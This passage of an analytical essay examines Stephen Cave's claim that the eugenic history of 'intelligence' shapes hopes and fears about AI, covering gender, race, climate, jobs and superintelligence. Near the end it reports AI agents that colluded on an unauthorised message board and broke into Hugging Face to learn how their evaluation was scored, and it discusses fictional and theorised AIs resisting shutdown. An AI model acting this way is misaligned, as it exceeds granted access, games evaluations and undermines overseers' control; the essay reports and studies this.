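The long history of intelligence also doesn't fit the record of women in computing very well. Women earned about 37% of American bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1984, and about 18% by 2010. Galton's ideas about genius can't have been less influential in 1984 than in 2010. They might have contributed to a stereotype that people later applied to programming, but something more recent must explain the fall. Leslie's own data raise a similar problem, because philosophers and mathematicians put more weight on brilliance than computer scientists did, yet their fields had larger shares of women.

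Cave also hypothesized that the hype about AI would perpetuate women's exclusion. In 2019, women held about one in five technical jobs at Google and Microsoft. The World Economic Forum estimated in 2023 that women made up about 30% of people working in AI, about four percentage points more than in 2016. The two figures cover different jobs, so they can't be compared directly. The slow rise since 2016 doesn't suggest that the hype made matters worse, though women might have gained more without the hype.

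Cave and Dihal extended the argument to race in *The Whiteness of AI* (2020). They observed that designers and film-makers usually give humanoid robots, voice assistants and the AIs in films white faces or white-sounding voices. They suggested that people imagine intelligent, professional and powerful machines as white because they associate those qualities with white people. They also suggested that white designers may treat white as normal, an explanation that doesn't depend on beliefs about intelligence. In *Publications*, Dihal counts more than 100 media outlets that covered the paper.

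The two of them and several colleagues later studied a century of popular films about AI and found that only about 8% of the AI scientists were women. Kerry McInerney, one of those colleagues, says on The Good Robot that many of the scientists in these films are lone geniuses or child prodigies. This is closer to the evidence Cave's argument needs than the survey of academics is, because it links genius, men and AI, but it doesn't show how many women the films put off.

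### Hopes of mastering nature

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, has said that he wants to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else", including climate change. Cave sees this as an example of an old hope of conquering nature with superior technology. He cites a tradition, going back at least to Adorno and Horkheimer's *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, that blames that hope for the environmental crisis. He also raises the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when one expects to be rescued. People who expect AI to fix the climate may feel less need to change how they consume.

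Some influential people do reason this way. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI. It is less clear whether ordinary people respond this way to a promised technical fix. In a 2016 study by Christine Merk and colleagues, Germans who were told about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere did not buy fewer carbon offsets than others.

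To show that AI makes the crisis worse, Cave wrote that training a single model had produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide. That figure, estimated by Emma Strubell and colleagues in 2019, was actually for a search through many possible designs for a model. They put the emissions from training one large model of the same family at under 100 kilograms. The estimate for the search was also 88 times too high. In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, where the search had taken place, recalculated its emissions at about 3,200 kilograms. Strubell's team had assumed less efficient hardware and data centres than Google's, and had not known that the search used small versions of each design.

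Yet the correction helped Cave's opponents only briefly. Patterson's team also estimated that training GPT-3, which OpenAI announced three months after Cave gave his paper, had emitted about 552,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. The International Energy Agency reported in April 2025 that data centres, which do much besides AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

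The same report gives Hassabis some support. The agency estimated that if industries widely adopted existing uses of AI, such as running factories and buildings more efficiently, they could avoid about 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2035. It expected data centres' electricity use to cause about 300 million tonnes of emissions that year. But it saw no momentum towards wide adoption. The saving therefore depends on decisions by companies and governments, so Cave's worry about motivation is still partly justified.

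Cave's history explains less here than it does for diversity. People offer carbon capture and nuclear fusion as ways to avoid consuming less, even though nobody calls those technologies intelligent. In the podcast, Cave traces the hope of remaking nature mainly to the idea of the *artificial*. He cites Francis Bacon, who thought, more than two centuries before "intelligence" became a common word, that science and "the arts" could restore something like Eden. He also says that "we mustn't be anti-tech" and credits technology with much of the world's prosperity.

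### Lawyers, clerks and benefit claimants

Cave thought that people worried too much about AI putting lawyers out of work because they associated intelligence with professionals. He said the worry might be partly justified, but that research showed AI was much more likely to affect people who were already marginalised.

He cites four books for this, by Ruha Benjamin, Virginia Eubanks, Safiya Noble and Cathy O'Neil. They deal mainly with automated systems that judge or misrepresent people, such as software that decides who gets welfare, and they don't forecast who will lose work. Such systems have done real harm. The Dutch tax authority selected childcare-benefit claims for checks using a risk model that gave higher scores to applicants who were not Dutch citizens. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and many of them fell into debt. The government resigned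 over the scandal in January 2021. But a newspaper might well have paid too little attention to such people and still have been right about lawyers' jobs.

Forecasts about jobs partly supported Cave when he was writing. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, with most of the risk falling on workers with low pay and little education. But in 2023 researchers from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed to language models, because the models work with text and code.

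The evidence since then is mixed and mostly concerns office work. In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the labour market as a whole that year.

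A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from the pre-pandemic trend. According to Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026), white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The gap came from employers hiring fewer people, not from layoffs. The report names AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom could also explain part of the gap, and the pre-pandemic trend may be a poor guide to what would have happened without AI.

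So the fear that Cave attributed to the prestige of intelligence looks better founded than it did in 2020. He was still partly right about who attracts concern. "White-collar" covers clerks and receptionists as well as lawyers, and the International Labour Organization estimated in 2025 that clerical jobs were the most exposed to AI. In rich countries, 9.6% of women's jobs were in its highest category of exposure, against 3.5% of men's. Cave's contrast between the professional elite and the welfare claimants in Eubanks's book leaves these women out.

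## Does the history explain the fear of superintelligence, and does it weaken the case for it?

Cave finally suggests that the history of intelligence makes people afraid of very clever machines. People who have absorbed the old idea that superior minds are natural masters may expect to become slaves when they hear that engineers are building minds superior to any human's. Cave thinks this helps explain why Western audiences have spent a century imagining rebellious machines, from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and the *Terminator* films.

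These examples fit Cave's explanation unevenly. Čapek's robots claim to be stronger and more intelligent than humans, whom they call parasites. But Čapek took "robot" from a Czech word for forced labour, and his robots are workers in revolt, so the play also draws on masters' fear of the people they exploit. In *2001*, the computer HAL kills astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. In *Terminator 2*, the military computer Skynet attacks when its operators try to shut it down. Neither computer claims that its intelligence entitles it to rule, and both could frighten an audience unfamiliar with the idea of natural slaves.

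Cave also considers who fears superintelligence. He quotes Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI and wrote in the New York Times in 2016 that the "loudest voices" on the dangers of superintelligence were "affluent white men". Crawford thought that such men might see a machine "apex predator" as the biggest threat because they did not face the discrimination that AI was already causing. Cave suggests instead that these men's privilege has long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, so they have the most to lose when something more intelligent appears. They would have to either hand their position over to the machines or give up the ideology that justified it.

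Crawford's remark was probably accurate, but affluent white men were also among the loudest people dismissing the danger. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) names the investor Marc Andreessen, the economist Tyler Cowen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun as leading "accelerationists", who fear that excessive caution will slow AI down. So the remark shows who had a platform, but little about why some of them were worried.

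Another problem with the dilemma is that many people who worry about superintelligence have already given up the ideology. They accept the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a brilliant machine could have making paperclips as its only goal. Nobody who believes this can also believe that superior intelligence alone makes someone fit to rule. Someone who did believe in rule by the cleverest might welcome a superintelligence, as the physicist Frank Tipler did when he argued that its goodness was inevitable. Cave could reply that remembering how self-declared superior races behaved is enough to make people afraid. That is plausible, but then the fear comes from knowing about conquest and doesn't require anyone to accept the conquerors' excuse for it.

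### What Cave claims about the fear

A reader could draw three conclusions from Cave's history. It might explain why people fear superintelligence. It might show that the fear diverts attention from people whom AI already harms. Or it might debunk the fear by removing a reason to think the danger is real.

Cave clearly offers the explanation, since he calls the fear "understandable". The claim about diverted attention also has some support. His introduction mentions misdirection of the debate towards "the concerns of those traditionally at the top of the dominance hierarchy", but when he discusses the five effects individually, he uses "misdirects" only for worries about professional jobs. He never says the danger is unreal. He came closer to discounting it in the 2017 essay, which he ended by advising readers to worry more about what humans might do with AI than about what AI might do by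 itself.

The best evidence that Cave would not want to debunk the fear is his review of the book on the singularity. It appeared in Literary Review's December 2016 issue, shortly before the essay, so he had begun to take the singularity seriously before he published any version of this argument. He had earlier been sceptical because he noticed enthusiasts projecting old fantasies of immortality and omnipotence onto the technology, but he decided that this didn't settle the question. He pointed out that humans dreamed of flying for thousands of years and now can fly. By the same reasoning, the long history of a fear doesn't show that it won't come true.

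### Do people outside the elite worry less?

Cave guesses that people outside the elite "might be less concerned" about superintelligence, since people who claim to be superior already oppress them. American surveys on AI in general mostly suggest the opposite. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 22% of American men, but only 12% of women, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Among AI experts the gap was wider, at 63% of men and 36% of women. In an older survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, 59% of Americans with household incomes above $100,000 supported developing AI, against 33% of those with incomes below $30,000.

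Comparisons between countries support Cave more. In a 25-country survey Pew published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea and about a fifth in India. We would expect roughly this pattern if the fear comes from a Western tradition, but also if people in fast-growing economies have had better experiences with new technology.

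All these questions were about AI in general, so a woman who told Pew she was worried may have been thinking of fake nude pictures or her job rather than superintelligence. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, asked 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI, and 64% thought nobody should develop it at least until it was proven safe and controllable. So the worry extends far beyond rich men, even if they talk about it most. None of these figures compares white people with others, which is the comparison most needed to test Crawford's remark.

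Even perfect figures would not reveal people's motives. If wealthy white men worried more than others, they might be afraid of losing status, or they might have read more about the subject. A more direct test would be to ask people how strongly they agree that the most intelligent should hold power, and then check whether those who agree are more afraid of intelligent machines, as Cave's explanation predicts.

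### Does the fear divert attention?

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who works mainly on AI safety, describes a quarrel between AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms such as bias and loss of privacy, and AI safety researchers, who concentrate on existential risk. He expected each side to be telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

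Whether those calls make sense depends partly on whether the two subjects compete for a fixed amount of attention. Häggström cites two early studies that suggest they don't. Erich Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after two open letters about extreme risks, though other events that year could explain the gain. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who had read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi added better evidence in 2025, in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, stories about existential risk increased concern about it without reducing concern about present harms. But these studies measure public opinion better than they measure spending by governments and funders.

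Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It counted 2,182 papers on AI safety. Eight of these mentioned race, six of them only incidentally, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities. The number of safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, and overtook the number of ethics papers.

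This follows partly from the definitions. The models had instructions to file social bias under ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a problem of advanced AI, so work on race would rarely count as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and add measures that don't depend on the label. Only three of the 254 papers that focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Several of the others found that safety measures did damage. For example, filters for toxic language wrongly penalised speakers of African American English. Safety researchers have good reason to care about that, so its absence from the safety papers is a real gap.

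But the study doesn't show that safety research displaced other work. Ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213 over the same period and stayed between 5% and 7% of the total, although their share fell at the machine learning and language conferences. Papers on race rose from 17 to 69. Most of the safety papers weren't about superintelligence either. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounted for 761 of them, while control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together accounted for 28. Counting papers by topic also doesn't show why a paper leaves out race. A paper on the internal workings of a language model may do so for the same reason that it leaves out old age or disability.

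### The eugenics genealogy

Cave's paper had 46 citations by April 2026, according to Crossref, a registry of academic publications. Others have made similar arguments about AI risk without relying on it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that predictions of disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Pinker has defended IQ research, so a person can suspect this kind of projection without sharing Cave's politics. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggested in 2017 that Silicon Valley's executives imagine a superintelligence as a ruthless company because they run ruthless companies.

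The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the best-known argument from history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in April 2024. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, movements concerned with improving humanity, reasoning better, doing good efficiently or protecting the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the wish to build AGI comes largely from these movements, and that these descend from Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

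Unlike Cave, who traces a concept, Gebru and Torres trace people and organisations, and they draw much stronger conclusions about them. They put those who want to build superintelligence and those who want to stop it in the same family. Häggström thought this absurd until he read more of Torres's work. He now grants that it has some merit, because the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction and then carried on racing. He still accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting misleadingly. They quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying that machines replacing us would be a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but omit the rest of the sentence, in which he says that bias and discrimination need urgent attention. Silva and Oduro stop the quotation at the same point.

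Other critics object to the TESCREAL bundle itself. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who agree that definitions of AGI contain values, warn that Gebru, Torres and other sceptics may treat their target as more uniform than it is. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the label helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share. But many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists, and Brennan thinks the real disagreement with Torres "is about factual matters", such as how likely AI is to kill everyone. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM*, a much ruder reply to a series of Torres's tweets, accuses Torres of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. It argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone with a eugenicist great-great-grandfather would be a eugenicist too.

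The accusation is fair if Cave's history is meant to show that AI isn't dangerous. But the origin of a belief is sometimes relevant. Suppose a man believes that a bridge will collapse, then learns that he got the idea from a film he saw as a child. He has lost his reason for believing it, though cracks found by an engineer would still be a good reason. Cave's history could similarly undermine the belief of someone who simply feels that a cleverer machine would want to rule. It could also make the popularity of the fear weaker evidence that the fear is justified, because many people may have got it from the same stories, but it doesn't rebut arguments that don't rely on those stories.

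Gebru and Torres also make an argument of that kind. They say in their abstract that nobody can properly test a system for safety without a definition of what it is for. This may be a good objection to building AGI, but it doesn't depend on Huxley's part in the history.

It is also easy to give this sort of explanation for why people dismiss the fear. Häggström speculates that some AI ethicists dismiss existential risk because they see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone. He admits that this is the most speculative part of his essay. It has the same weakness as using Cave's history to debunk the fear of superintelligence, because an ethicist could dismiss the risk for that reason and still be right.

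### The case that doesn't depend on a right to rule

The best-known arguments for existential risk define intelligence by what a system can do. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They also gave a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is a very large set of possible environments that give rewards. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. An agent gets a high score if it does well in many environments. The formula does not imply that an agent with a high score deserves anything.

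Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the risk widely known, similarly uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it as the work of predicting and steering the world. Calling someone "intelligent" in either sense is hardly praise, since people can use these skills to do harm.

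Critics can reply that such definitions still retain a feature of intelligence testing, since Legg and Hutter's formula ranks every possible agent by a single number, much as IQ ranks people. The number is also less objective than it looks. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that it depends heavily on the programming language used to measure the length of the descriptions, and that a perverse choice of language can make a very capable agent score badly. In an article quoted in *Against TESCREALISM*, the journalist Dave Troy calls the fear of superintelligence "rooted in a hierarchical and zero-sum view of intelligence".

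The risk doesn't seem to depend on a single scale of intelligence, which weakens this objection. Häggström agrees that intelligence has many dimensions, and wrote in 2024 that he was smarter than GPT-4 in some respects and less smart in others. His argument requires only that a machine could far surpass humans in the abilities "relevant to the ability to take over the world", such as persuasion, deception and AI research, even if it were hopeless at other things, like comforting a child.

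Critics also suspect a hidden assumption that intelligent beings want to dominate. Anthony Zador and LeCun argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that humans have this drive because they evolved as social primates, and that machines needn't have it. They are probably right about the drive. But the usual argument for the risk relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system the same intermediate aims. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease, win at chess or make paperclips will usually do better with more money and computing power, and will do worse if someone switches it off or changes its goal. It therefore has a reason to gather resources and resist interference, even without a drive to dominate.

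One can dispute this without mentioning history. In *Instrumental divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would lean towards preserving its desires and keeping its options open, but that it would have no general tendency to acquire resources or preserve itself. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. Gallow's result is a better reason to discount the risk than anything about Galton, because it concerns what the machines would do. But it leaves open what happens when developers train systems to pursue goals that are not random.

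The history of conquest can also support the fear. Europeans took other people's land in the name of Christianity, farming, technology and intelligence, which suggests that their ability and desire to take it mattered more than the justification. Near the beginning of *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells asks whether humans can complain about the Martians when European settlers had exterminated the Tasmanians. Cave cites the novel as an early case of people expecting superior minds to enslave them, but Wells's Martians have a dying planet and better weapons, so they don't need a theory of natural slavery to invade.

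Colonial conquest is an imperfect comparison for superintelligence. The conquerors brought smallpox and found local allies, as Hernán Cortés did in Mexico, so superior technology was only part of their advantage. They were also humans who wanted land and gold. Conquest therefore shows what a large difference in power makes possible, but it isn't evidence of what a machine would want.

### How AI systems behaved in 2026

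For that, the behaviour of actual systems is better evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR (August 2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

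Nothing in this account suggests that the agents thought themselves superior or wanted to rule anyone. They broke into another organisation's computers as a means to something else, roughly as instrumental convergence predicts. This is only one incident, and an evaluation of hacking skills encourages hacking, so it may be a poor guide to how agents behave in ordinary work.

METR (October 2026) then examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate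 for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk will grow as the models become more capable, unless the safeguards and training also improve.
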